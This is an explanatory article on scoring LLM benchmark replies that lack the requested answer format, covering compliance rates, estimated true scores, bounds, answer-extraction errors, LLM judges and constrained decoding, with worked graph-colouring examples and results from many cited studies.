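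Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave no answer for 15 of the 20 impossible beams. It calculated the limit correctly in all ten separate questions and solved 16 of the 20 possible beams. Ten of the 15 runs without an answer reached a 45-minute time limit, and the other five had repeated software errors. Yang and Wang counted all 15 as failures to reject the beam, but rerunning them with more time and working software might have produced some rejections.

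## How can a missing answer be scored separately from a wrong one?

A strict score, like Yang and Wang's count, treats replies without the requested object as wrong. Leaving these replies out makes a model that answers only the easy questions look better than one that tries them all. One remedy is to report both how often the model returns the right kind of object and how often it returns a correct one. Do and colleagues defined both measures in their 2024 study of output formats and proposed a way to combine them.

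Suppose a model gets 200 graph-colouring problems like the five-vertex ring, but with graphs of various sizes. It returns a full colouring for 120 of them, and 90 of these colourings are legal. Of the other 80 replies, 50 are programs that nobody ran, 20 are partial colourings and 10 copy the sample.

### Four scores and a variance

For each reply i, let F_i be 1 if the reply follows the output contract and 0 if it doesn't. Let E_i be 1 if the extracted answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. With n replies, the scores are:

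- The *format-following score* is the compliance rate, (F_1 + … + F_n) / n. Here it is 120/200, or 60%.
- The *systematic score* is the strict score, (E_1F_1 + … + E_nF_n) / n. Here it is 90/200, or 45%.
- The *true score* is the average of E_i with a perfect extractor, one that finds the model's answer whatever form it takes.
- The *estimated true score* is the strict score divided by the compliance rate. Here it is 45/60, or 75%. If no reply complies, Do and colleagues set it to zero.

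They need the estimate because nobody has a perfect extractor. It amounts to the share of correct answers among the 120 compliant replies.

*Format bias* is the variance of a model's estimated true scores when it answers the same questions in k formats. If the scores are e_1 to e_k and their mean is m, the format bias is ((e_1 − m)² + … + (e_k − m)²) / k. A model with estimated true scores of 75%, 70% and 50% in three formats has a mean of 65% and a format bias of about 117, in squared percentage points.

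The estimate suits correct answers in the wrong format, such as a legal colouring written out in prose. A perfect extractor would find that colouring, but it can't find one in a program that hasn't been run. None of the 80 non-compliant replies in the example contains a full colouring, so the true score, as Do and colleagues define it, is 45%, the same as the strict score. The 75% estimates how often the model would have been right if it had returned a colouring every time.

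The estimate also depends on what counts as compliance. The software from Do and colleagues checks that the wrapping characters are present and that the text inside is of the right type, such as a list. A similar check on the colouring task would accept a copied "A=1, B=2, C=3" or a partial colouring in the right format. Compliance would then be 150/200, or 75%, and the estimated true score would fall to 60% for the same replies. For this task, the check should at least count the vertices.

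### Are the missing answers like the others?

Raising the estimate from 45% to 75% requires assuming that the model would have solved 60 of the 80 missing problems, the same 75% success rate as on the rest. That is reasonable if the model replaces answers with code or examples at random. If it does so more often on harder graphs, the 120 compliant replies are mostly for easier graphs, and 75% is too high.

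Some evidence suggests that models leave out answers more often when tasks are harder. In *PACIFIC*, Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar and colleagues (2025) gave models chains of 3 to 15 short functions to work through without running them. As the chains got longer, accuracy fell and missing answers generally became more common. The increase was steep for gpt-oss-120b, which had the best overall accuracy of the six models and made most of its errors by breaking the format. Llama 4 Maverick rarely left out answers, even on long chains. However, longer outputs lowered accuracy without much effect on missing answers, so not every kind of difficulty makes models break the required format.

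One partial correction is to estimate the score separately for small and large graphs. Suppose the 200 problems divide like this:

| Graphs | Replies | Compliant | Correct | Estimated true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Large | 100 | 40 | 14 | 35% |

The two groups are the same size, so the combined estimate is the average of 95% and 35%, which is 65%. The overall compliance rate and strict score haven't changed, but the estimate is 10 points lower. The new estimate still assumes that, within each group, the problems with missing answers are no harder than the others.

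Real data show how badly this assumption can fail. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked three very small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Ray recorded whether each answer was correct even when the JSON was faulty, so it is possible to compare the estimate with a measured score:

| Task | Compliance | Strict score | Estimated true score | Measured score |
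|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 33.0% | 3.3% | 10% | 32.2% |
| True/false logic | 33.3% | 27.2% | 82% | 36.8% |
| Tracking objects | 98.7% | 29.0% | 29% | 29.0% |
| All five tasks | 61.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% | 19.7% |

The estimate is far too low for arithmetic and far too high for logic. On arithmetic, the models were right in about 43% of the replies that broke the format but only 10% of those that followed it. On logic, the figures were about 14% and 82%. The close match over all five tasks is mostly luck, because these errors cancel out.

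Splitting the data doesn't help here, because the five separate estimates average about 24%, further from the measured 19.7% than the single overall estimate. Separate estimates help when differences between the groups explain the missing answers, as graph size does in the invented example. They can increase the error when compliance and correctness are linked within a group. Ray's models are tiny and their fault was usually a bad wrapper, so errors of this size may not occur when larger models substitute something else for the answer.

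Another option is to estimate the true score. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) does this by having a language model judge whether each reply means the same as the correct answer, whatever its form. A judge can recover a colouring from prose, though it makes mistakes. It can't help when the reply is a program that hasn't been run, because the program contains no colouring.

### Bounds that don't need the assumption

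If every reply had contained a colouring and the 120 existing answers had stayed the same, the model would have scored between 45% and 85%. The lower figure (90/200) assumes it would have got all 80 missing problems wrong, and the upper (170/200) assumes it would have got them all right.

The lower bound is the strict score, and the upper bound adds the share of non-compliant replies, so the gap between them is the share of missing answers, here 40 points. Splitting the graphs by size gives bounds of 76% to 96% for small graphs and 14% to 74% for large ones, but doesn't change the overall bounds of 45% to 85%.

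Bounds like these are standard in statistics. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) traces this family of bounds to work by Horowitz and Manski in 1995. The bounds are often too wide to be useful. For example, Ray's measured arithmetic score of 32.2% lies within bounds that run from 3.3% to 70.3%.

Even wide bounds can prevent a false conclusion. Suppose a second model returns a colouring for all 200 graphs and gets 60% of them right. It is the better choice for someone who needs colourings and will use the replies as they are. But it may not be better at colouring graphs, because the first model's score could be anywhere from 45% to 85%.

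Extra information can narrow the range. If 6 of the 20 partial colourings already contain a clash, those 6 can fairly be counted as wrong, and the upper bound falls to 82%. Running the 50 programs doesn't help in the same way, because a correct program doesn't show that the model could have worked out the colouring in text. More formal methods use another model's predictions about the missing cases. In a partly simulated customer-service experiment, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) found that such predictions narrowed the bounds by about 89% on average.

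Even a small share of missing answers can matter when the effect under study is also small. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a conversation full of "yes" or "no" verdicts influences a model's next verdict. The software couldn't read 7.09% of the replies, mostly from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, and the main analysis left them out. That analysis found an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. Filling in the missing verdicts in the two most extreme ways gave a range from 0.03 to 0.32, so the true effect could be close to zero. Temkit calls the headline figure the optimistic end of that range.

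The same check can also show that the way unreadable answers are scored makes little difference. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven models judged whether answers were correct, and 5.8% of their verdicts were unreadable. Counting these all as positive, counting them all as negative or dropping them changed a model's error rate by at most 6.1 percentage points, and by less than 2 points for five of the seven models.

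### What "reliable" means

Do and colleagues give a condition for when their estimate is reliable. They want a margin of error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, and their formula gives the lowest compliance rate that achieves this:

compliance ≥ 1 / (1 + n(ε/(ts))²)

Here n is the number of replies, ε is the margin (0.05), and s is the standard deviation of the scores among compliant replies. The value t comes from a standard statistical table and is close to 2 unless there are few compliant replies. The estimate needs more compliant replies when their scores vary a lot.

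In the colouring example, s is about 0.435 and t is about 1.98, so the minimum compliance rate is 59.7%. The actual rate is 60%, so the 75% estimate only just counts as reliable.

But the formula treats the 120 compliant replies as a random sample of all 200. It accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the missing problems are harder. The proof that the estimate approaches the true score as the number of compliant replies grows relies on the same assumption. With 2,000 problems and the same 75% success rate among compliant replies, a compliance rate of about 13% would be enough to pass, even though the bounds would be 87 points apart.

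The condition also fails when the compliant replies all get the same score. The standard deviation is then zero, so any compliance rate satisfies the formula. If only 2 of 200 replies were compliant and both were correct, the estimate of 100% would count as reliable.

Very low compliance affected some of the published averages. When Mistral 7B had to put its answers to one benchmark in triple quotation marks, 0.03% of its replies complied and its estimated score was 100%. That score contributes 10 points to Mistral's average of 24.64% for quotation marks.

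### What Do and colleagues found

The study covered 15 formats and eight tasks, including general knowledge, school mathematics and ranking scientific documents. Two formats were for multiple-choice answers, seven were wrappers such as bold type or double brackets, four were kinds of list, and two paired labels with values. The four main models were Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). All are now old, so the results are mainly useful as history and as a test of the method.

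Mistral had the largest gap on multiple-choice questions. Its estimated score was 58.69% when it had to give the letter of an option and 4.22% when it had to give the option's text. The second score is a poor measure of what Mistral knew, because at most 2.2% of its replies followed that instruction in any of the four set-ups averaged. In one reply that Do and colleagues print, Mistral chose "A. yes" and explained why, but kept the letter and left out the required tags.

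ChatGPT scored 61.07% with letters and 42.04% with text, a gap of 19 points. Much of this gap comes from one set-up in which no text reply complied, so the text estimate was zero by definition. Without that set-up, the gap is about 6 points.

In one clear case of code-for-answer failure, Gemma was asked to mark documents as relevant or irrelevant and give the result "as a Python list", but it often wrote a program instead. Do and colleagues don't say how many of its replies were programs. When the prompt asked for no explanation, none of its replies complied. The phrase "as a Python list" may have caused the substitution, and "a list of 0s and 1s in square brackets" might have worked better.

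Do and colleagues suggest that the differences between formats come from *format-token bias*. On this view, a model gives a higher probability to the characteristic tokens of formats it saw much more often in training, so it handles those formats better. This would explain why JSON worked better than YAML, a less common format for the same kind of data. They didn't examine the models' training data, though, and their main evidence is that extra training on the weaker formats removed most of the differences.

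They tried three remedies on ChatGPT, using the seven wrappers and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The first was to repeat the format instruction three times, and the second was to add one or five worked examples to the prompt. The third was *fine-tuning*, or further training, on 6,500 examples, with more examples for the formats ChatGPT handled worst.

The headline result is that the variance across wrappers fell from 235.33 to 0.71. Recalculating from the published scores shows that these are variances of the strict score, although the paper defines format bias by the estimated true score. The estimated scores give these figures:

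| Remedy | Average compliance | Average estimated score | Format bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 59.8% | 61.1 |
| Repeated instruction | 68.5% | 58.3% | 146.8 |
| One example | 79.2% | 57.9% | 43.8 |
| Five examples | 85.3% | 53.2% | 32.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6% | 73.8% | 0.9 |

Fine-tuning still gives a much higher score. The training questions came from MMLU's training set, so some of the gain may come from training on similar questions.

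Do and colleagues report that repeating the instructions reduced format bias, apparently because they compared 146.8 with 235.33, the figure for strict scores. In the recalculation, which compares like with like, format bias more than doubled. A single wrapper, in which the model had to fill in a placeholder, caused the increase. Compliance with it fell from 96% to 9%, and Do and colleagues found that the repeated placeholders had confused the model. Across the other six wrappers, repetition did reduce the variance, from about 63 to 19.

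Worked examples reduced format bias but also lowered the average estimated score, by 6.6 points with five examples. The extra compliant replies may have been to harder questions, or the examples may have made the answers worse, and we can't tell which from the estimate.

*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) later extended the training idea from wrappers to question types, using matched multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions.

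### Compliance in newer models

Newer models usually follow simple format instructions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) asked for one of four labels, and 98.49% of replies were usable. *Lost in Translation* (2026) asked for JSON in several languages, and most closed models complied every time. Nearly all open models with more than 2 billion parameters complied over 95% of the time, while smaller ones complied less than 90% of the time. One exception among the larger models was LLaVA-Critic-7B, which complied only 69.3% of the time despite being specially trained as a judge.

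Reasoning before answering can also reduce format failures. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long procedures, found these in roughly a tenth of replies for most models, but they became negligible when the models could reason first.

Some recent models still do badly when the required output format is more complicated. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports that when models answered questions about individual papers, 65% of outputs from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 42% from a 122-billion-parameter version were broken. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 followed the format every time. The most common fault was a wrong label, such as "result" where the prompt asked for "answers", which software can often repair. In another part of the test, the most common fault was a correct label with an empty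 list, which leaves no answer to recover.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured format compliance and correctness separately, so it didn't need to estimate the true score. Six open-weight models answered science, mathematics and logic questions in one of four formats. On average, 55.7% of replies had a valid format, and 57.3% of all replies were correct, including those in an invalid format.

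The two measures can rank models differently. OLMo 3 7B answered 64.2% of the questions correctly but used a valid format only 39.3% of the time, while Qwen3-8B answered 55.9% correctly and used a valid format 77.6% of the time. A strict score would give OLMo at most 39.3% and hide its higher accuracy.

Lee and colleagues also compared these answers with free-form answers. Asking for a format lowered the average accuracy of all six open-weight models. Of four closed models, only the oldest, GPT-5 nano, lost accuracy on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better with a format.

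All of these rates measure how often replies follow a format, so they don't show how many failures were substitutions. A low failure rate still limits the problem. If 98.49% of replies are usable, the bounds are only about 1.5 points apart.

### What a benchmark should publish

Some recent studies already report most of what is needed to score missing answers separately. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) gives both the share of valid outputs and a strict accuracy that counts every invalid output as wrong. It also states the minimum share of valid outputs a test run needs to be included in the detailed analysis, and it excludes one of its 21 runs, which had only 57.7%.

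*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) retries invalid replies and calculates its scores only from valid ones. It reports 626 valid trials for GPT-5.1 and 554 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If both models attempted the same 626 trials, Gemini has 72 missing answers. Its scores would be 11.5 points higher if all of these were counted as right than if all were counted as wrong, which could be enough to change its rank.

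The minimum is a count of each type of reply, the compliance rate, the strict score and the bounds. A full table for the colouring example might look like this:

| | All graphs | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct colouring | 90 | 76 | 14 |
| Wrong colouring | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Unrun code | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Partial colouring | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Copied sample | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| **Total replies** | 200 | 100 | 100 |
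| Compliance rate | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Strict score | 45% | 76% | 14% |
| Bounds | 45–85% | 76–96% | 14–74% |

Readers can calculate the estimated true score from these numbers. A real benchmark would probably also need rows for refusals, correct answers in the wrong format, and truncated replies.

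## How far do answer extractors distort the score?

The counts for the colouring example assume that the software read every reply correctly. Real extractors miss some correct answers and find others that the model never gave. In the worst case below, the software marked 79% of a benchmark's questions wrong although the model had answered them correctly.

### From a reply to a score

The software usually normalises an extracted answer before checking it, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as the spaces in "A = 1".

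Extraction can easily go wrong on the five-vertex ring. Suppose the rule takes the first run of letter-and-number pairs, and a model writes, "The sample A=1, B=2, C=3 was for a triangle, so the ring needs A=1, B=2, C=1, D=2, E=3." The rule extracts the sample answer, so a correct reply looks like a copied example. Taking the last run would work for this reply but fail on one that mentions the sample at the end.

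A looser rule might ignore the letters and take the last five numbers between 1 and 3, but this rule can extract a colouring from a program. Suppose the model writes a function, without running it, that numbers the vertices 0 to 4 and lists their neighbours. The list ends with `3: [2, 4], 4: [3, 0]`, and the last line containing any numbers is `for colour in (1, 2, 3)`. The rule extracts 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. This is a legal colouring of the ring, so the verifier accepts it and the model gets full marks for writing code instead of an answer. Five random colours are legal about 12% of the time, so an accidental match like this is unsurprising.

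Strict rules have the opposite problem of missing answers written in an unexpected format. A rule that accepts only pairs joined by equals signs would miss "A: 1, B: 2, C: 1, D: 2, E: 3" and the correct colouring written in prose.

### How often the rule finds nothing

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) measured these errors for 36 open-weight models on 15 benchmarks. The prompts told the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by their answer. A *regular expression* (a pattern for matching text) then extracted whatever came after those words. If it found nothing, the reply counted as a parsing failure.

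On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 29 of the 36 models had failure rates below 1%. The exceptions could be extreme, and a model that did well on one benchmark could do badly on another:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6% | 6.3% | 54.1% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.0% | 16.2% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.1% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
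| Llama-3 70B | 0.0% | 25.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0% | 0.6% | 6.3% |

Larger models usually failed less, but Llama-3 70B did far worse on MATH than the 8B version.

To find out how many correct answers the pattern missed, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had NVIDIA's Nemotron-Super model label every reply as right or wrong, given the question and the reference answer. Human labels on a sample of 3,212 replies agreed with Nemotron's 97.5% of the time.

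The labels show that models with similar extraction failure rates can differ widely in how many of their unparseable replies are correct. About 78% of Llama-3 70B's unparseable replies on MATH were correct, so the regular expression lowered its score by more than 70 points. Only about 29% of EuroLLM 1.7B's unparseable replies on ARC-Challenge were correct, which is little better than guessing among four options. A better extractor would greatly raise Llama's score, but most of the answers it recovered from EuroLLM would be wrong.

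Some parsing failures were probably truncations, because replies were limited to 2,048 tokens. A truncated reply can still contain an answer, though. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, 28 of Ministral-3 14B's replies were unparseable, and Nemotron judged 15 of those correct.

### Correct answers lost in the comparison

A low parsing failure rate doesn't guarantee a fair score. SmolLM 1.7B had a failure rate of 0.0% on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, yet it lost 79.2 points when the software compared its answers with the stored ones. Qwen-3 32B lost an average of 23.8 points on multiple-choice benchmarks, only 0.5 of them because of parsing failures. The loss moved it down about 18 places in a ranking of 36 models.

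Multiple-choice answers had to match the correct letter exactly, so these models may have been marked wrong for adding the option's text after the letter. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give a clearer example from MATH. Falcon-3 7B correctly answered 45 and put it after "Final answer:" as instructed, but the software marked it wrong because the model had wrapped the number in typesetting code that draws a box around it.

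### Replacing the rule with a model

*BERT-as-a-Judge* proposes a remedy of the same name, a small model with 210 million parameters that reads the question, the reply and the reference answer, and estimates the probability that the reply is correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained it on about a million replies labelled by Nemotron. This table shows how often each method agreed with Nemotron's labels on four benchmarks. SQuAD-v2 and DROP ask questions about a passage.

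| Method | MMLU | SQuAD-v2 | DROP | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | 88.1% | 72.3% | 77.0% | 73.3% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge (0.21B) | 98.5% | 89.3% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 50.2% | 62.7% | 69.3% | 58.7% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, fine-tuned | 94.3% | 84.9% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 98.3% | 81.1% | 92.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 98.6% | 81.1% | 89.5% | 93.6% |
| JudgeLM 33B | 66.6% | 53.5% | 49.3% | 45.5% |

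The trained judge easily beats the regular expression and roughly matches general-purpose models about 60 times its size. JudgeLM, though built for grading, did worse than the regular expression on all four.

The comparison slightly favours BERT-as-a-Judge over the larger models. It was trained on Nemotron's labels and then tested against them, so it may have learned some of Nemotron's labelling biases as well as how to recognise a correct answer. The high agreement with human labels limits how much this can matter.

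The trained judge can be run on fewer replies by using it only when the regular expression finds nothing. On multiple-choice benchmarks, this raised average accuracy only from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the judge was used on every reply. Most of the regular expression's mistakes there were in replies where it had found something, so the judge was not used on them.

The trained judge also did badly on some sets of replies that often lacked a final answer. For Ministral-3 3B on the 2025 AIME, where 87% of replies were unparseable, the judge agreed with Nemotron on only 56.7% of replies, while the regular expression agreed on 80.0%. The gap is seven problems out of 30, which is weak evidence, but a reliable judge matters most for replies like these.

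For tasks like the ring, which need a verifier, it makes more sense to use a model only to find the colouring.

### Strict and lenient scores

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, scored the same replies in two ways. Their strict score uses a fixed extraction rule for each task. For mathematics, the prompt asked for a last line with four hash signs and the answer. Their lenient score comes from searching the whole reply for a likely answer. The two scores differ enormously for Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters:

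| Task and prompt | Strict score | Lenient score | No answer extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, question only | 4.2% | 45.4% | 228 of 238 |
| GSM8K, "think step by step" | 0.8% | 44.5% | 234 of 238 |
| GSM8K, worked examples | 2.1% | 50.8% | 232 of 238 |
| MATH levels 1–3, question only | 3.8% | 45.0% | 0 of 238 |
| ARC-Challenge, question only | 30.3% | 84.9% | 0 of 238 |

Manik and Wang use the lenient score only to diagnose failures, not to rank models. They want the ranking to show how a model performs in a working system, and a system that expects an answer in a certain place can't use one buried in a page of reasoning. The lenient score may also be wrong, because a search through unfinished reasoning may pick up a number the model would later have rejected, or miss one it was about to reach.

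Much of the reasoning was probably unfinished. Phi-4-Reasoning took about 4.9 seconds per reply on ARC-Challenge (256-token limit), 9.7 on GSM8K (512) and 19.3 on MATH (1,024). The time roughly doubled each time the limit did, as you would expect if most replies ran until the software cut them off. Manik and Wang attribute the failures to missing final answers, formatting and long reasoning traces, but a higher limit might have fixed many of them.

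The zeros in the last column don't guarantee that the extractor read the answers correctly. On ARC-Challenge, the strict extractor found a letter in every reply, yet the score was close to chance. Results on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, suggest why. In the first version of the data, option A was correct for every question, and Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 99.6% and 100% on the 238-question set, with no missing answers. Manik and Wang then shuffled the options and changed the extractor and part of the prompt. On the 500-question version, Phi-4-Reasoning's scores fell to between 0.6% and 10.0%, and the new extractor found no answer in 89% to 98% of replies.

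The paper treats the original scores as an artefact of the order of the options. But that order doesn't easily explain why most replies suddenly had no readable answer. It seems more likely that the old extractor was finding an "A" in unfinished reasoning, perhaps in a repeated list of options or even as the English word "A". If so, the loose extraction rule and the badly ordered data together produced an almost perfect score from replies with almost no usable answers.

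Changing the prompt can make the choice of extractor matter less. In a test with four models on ARC-Challenge, the original step-by-step prompt told models to return only a letter. The average strict score was 57.9%, and a second extractor gave 72.9% for the same replies. When the prompt allowed a few steps of reasoning and asked for the letter on a marked last line, the scores were 89.3% and 92.0%, so the gap between extractors fell from 15 points to less than 3.

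### Leaving out unreadable replies

Some benchmarks calculate accuracy only from the replies they can read, as the study of medical expert logic did. This gives the estimated true score from the previous section, with all its assumptions about the missing answers. It can reward a model for failing to answer. The last column here is calculated from the published scores and rates of missing answers in Manik and Wang:

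| Model, task and prompt | Readable replies | Score over all replies | Score over readable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning, GSM8K, question only | 4.2% | 4.2% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-26B, TruthfulQA, step by step | 49.2% | 41.8% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B, TruthfulQA, worked examples | 84.4% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B, TruthfulQA, step by step | 99.8% | 51.0% | 51.1% |

Phi-4-Reasoning gave readable answers to ten of 238 GSM8K questions, and all ten were correct. Scoring only those ten would give it 100%, while the best model in the study got 81.9% on the same benchmark with all replies counted.

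The Gemma results are a more realistic warning than a score based on ten replies, which nobody would take seriously. With the step-by-step prompt, Gemma-4-26B answered fewer questions correctly than the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B, but it scores 34 points higher when unreadable replies are left out. Leaving them out also makes the step-by-step prompt look slightly better than worked examples for Gemma-4-26B, although the worked examples produced far more correct answers.

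The score over readable replies can still be useful next to the score over all replies, because it can help separate a loss of reasoning ability from a failure to give an answer. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate sentences into logical formulas and to build counterexamples to invalid arguments, then tested whether this helped with a third task, choosing which of six conclusions follow from some premises. The score over all replies fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, mostly because the share of replies that chose any conclusion fell from 97.3% to 61.0%. Accuracy among the replies that did choose fell only from 37.7% to 35.0%.

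Most of the damage therefore came from missing answers. The trained model often repeated the six conclusions, or wrote long chains of numbered steps, without choosing a conclusion. Someone who needs answers would still be much worse off with the trained model, which the 35.0% alone does not show.

### How studies check their extractors

Rabern and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract answers, then audited 100 extractions from right and wrong replies across all three tasks. They checked whether each extraction was faithful to the reply, regardless of whether the answer was correct. GPT-4o did the first check and flagged five cases. A person reviewed those five and ten of the others, and found one clear error and one doubtful case. In the clear error, the model had changed part of its answer midway through the reply, and the extractor had kept the old version. Rabern and colleagues estimated the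 extractor's accuracy at 98–99%.

That figure depends heavily on GPT-4o's ability to catch its own mistakes. A person checked only ten of the 95 extractions that GPT-4o had passed. They found no errors, but with a sample that small the error rate could still be as high as about a quarter, so the human review adds little evidence about the other 85.

Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, did a much larger check. They tested eight models on travel questions, such as the total price of several train tickets, both as separate problems and within a conversation. A travel assistant doesn't normally put its answers in a fixed format, so they used Qwen3 30B to extract them. They checked 5,760 extractions by hand, 30 for each combination of model, task and set-up. Extraction accuracy was between 95% and 99% on each task.

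The extractor's accuracy also varied by model, from 93.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies to 98.6% on Command A's. If every mistake turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the extractor alone could put Gemini about 5 points behind Command A. The extractor, Qwen3 30B, was also one of the eight models tested, but its accuracy was higher on two other models' replies than on its own, so there is no clear sign of bias towards its own replies.

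Kartáč and colleagues corrected for these mistakes with a method called *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form, it takes the extractor's score over all replies and adds the average difference between the human and extractor scores in the checked sample. If the extractor's score is 70%, and the human score in the sample is 3 points higher than the extractor's, the corrected score is 73%. The sample has to be random, and a small one makes the correction noisy. With 30 checked replies, one extra mistake can move the corrected score by 3.3 points.

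### When the extractor supplies the answer

A regular expression can only copy text from the reply, but a language model used as an extractor can also solve the problem. Asked to extract five colours from "A=1, B=2, and continue in the same way", it might return 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, which avoids the clash that following the instruction would have caused. If the reply contains a function but not its output, the extractor might work out the output itself. In both cases the tested model gets credit for the extractor's work. The risk is probably greatest when the extractor is given the original problem or has to fill in a fixed set of fields.

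Small repairs can also distort the score. The software for *LogicSkills* repairs badly formed formulas before checking them. Adding a missing bracket at the end of a formula is usually harmless. But the formulas for "if everything is a rath, then x is uffish" and "everything that is a rath is uffish" can differ only in where the brackets go, so a repair that moves them could turn a wrong translation into a correct one. There is no evidence that this happened. When the trained Llama model failed to choose a conclusion, the extractor appropriately returned "Indeterminate" rather than supplying one.

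Kartáč and colleagues gave their extractor a list of all the relevant places when it read a walking route. The list helps the extractor recognise names, but could also lead it to add a stop that was missing from the reply. Their human check found 98% accuracy on this task, so such additions must have been rare.

An ordinary random audit can miss this problem, because a model that usually answers gives the extractor few chances to invent an answer. A better audit would deliberately include replies with no answer, such as unrun functions, partial colourings, refusals and empty text. The extractor should return "no answer" for all of them. Any colouring it returns instead is invented, and correct inventions are the most worrying because a verifier would accept them. Including complete colourings with one clash would also show whether the extractor corrects errors. If the extractor invents no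 answers in 100 replies that lack one, its true invention rate on such replies is probably below about 3%.

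## Does forcing the output format remove the problem?

Do and colleagues tried repeating the format instruction, but a model can still ignore a repeated instruction. *Constrained decoding*, the method behind the constrained generation in the Polish exam study, prevents this. A model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained-decoding software finds the tokens that could come next without breaking the required format and sets the probability of all the others to zero, so the model can only choose an allowed token. The format might be a regular expression, a grammar, or a *schema*, which lists the fields of an object and the type of value each one takes.

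If the format allows only a list of numbers, the model can't return an unrun program, but it can still fill the list without working out the answer.

### What the software guarantees

Suppose a schema for the five-vertex ring requires a list of exactly five whole numbers from 1 to 3, but the model is about to write a function instead. For its first token, it gives `def` (the start of a Python function) a probability of 97% and an opening square bracket 2%. The schema allows only the bracket, so the bracket's probability becomes 100%. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, in which each allowed token's probability p becomes p/Z, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step. Here Z is only 0.02 because the model was about to write a function.

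The model now has to produce five numbers. It might write [1, 1, 1, 1, 1], which satisfies the schema although every pair of neighbours clashes. A model that copies 1, 2, 3 from the sample has to add two more colours. If it adds 1, 1, the result looks like an ordinary wrong answer. If it adds 1, 2, the colouring is legal, and nobody can tell that it began as a copy.

A looser schema might not even keep code out, because an answer field that accepts any text can hold a whole function. Lee and colleagues found a similar failure in GPT-5.4 nano. When a grammar forced its answers to mathematics problems into XML, a format that labels each part of a text with tags, its accuracy fell by 59 points to 29.5%. Its replies became much shorter, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and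 grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training on structured output concentrated on JSON.

At the other extreme, a grammar could allow only the 30 legal colourings of the ring. Every complete reply would be correct, even from a model that chose its tokens at random, so the score would reflect the grammar rather than the model's ability. Nguyen and colleagues call rules that exclude invalid answers *validity constraints*, as opposed to *format constraints*. Theirs were much milder than this grammar. In the Last Letter task, where the model joins the last letters of four names, they required an answer of exactly four letters. Across their Last Letter tests, validity constraints helped more consistently than format constraints, with gains of up to 17.4%.

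Constrained decoding doesn't guarantee valid syntax in practice. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it raised the compliance rate from 55.7% to 92.2%. Some of the remaining replies may have failed because they ran out of tokens before they were complete. A constraint can also make answers worse if it fits poorly with how the model splits text into tokens, as happened with numbered statements in the Polish exam study.

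### Valid answers that are wrong

DSR-Bench (He et al.), a test of data structures, uses schemas throughout. For example, the answer to a question about the order in which to visit the items in a tree had to be a list of integers. A check of 1,620 trials with nine models found no schema violations.

Many of the answers were still wrong. GPT-5, the best of the 13 models tested, scored 0.79 on the main problems and 0.46 on the hardest ones, while Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.09 on the main problems. Models confused keys with values, deleted the wrong items and invented entries. On the longest problems about graphs of points in space, all of GPT-4.1's errors came from dropping points partway through the work. A list with some integers missing still satisfies a schema that requires a list of integers.

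Because of the check, bad formatting probably doesn't explain most of the low scores, although He and colleagues mention unparsable outputs from Qwen3-8B. The check can't show how many models would have returned code or a partial answer if the software had allowed it.

Ray measured what happens to such failures. The same three very small models answered the same problems twice, once with a request for JSON and once with an enforced schema that had room only for the answer:

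| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in a valid format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
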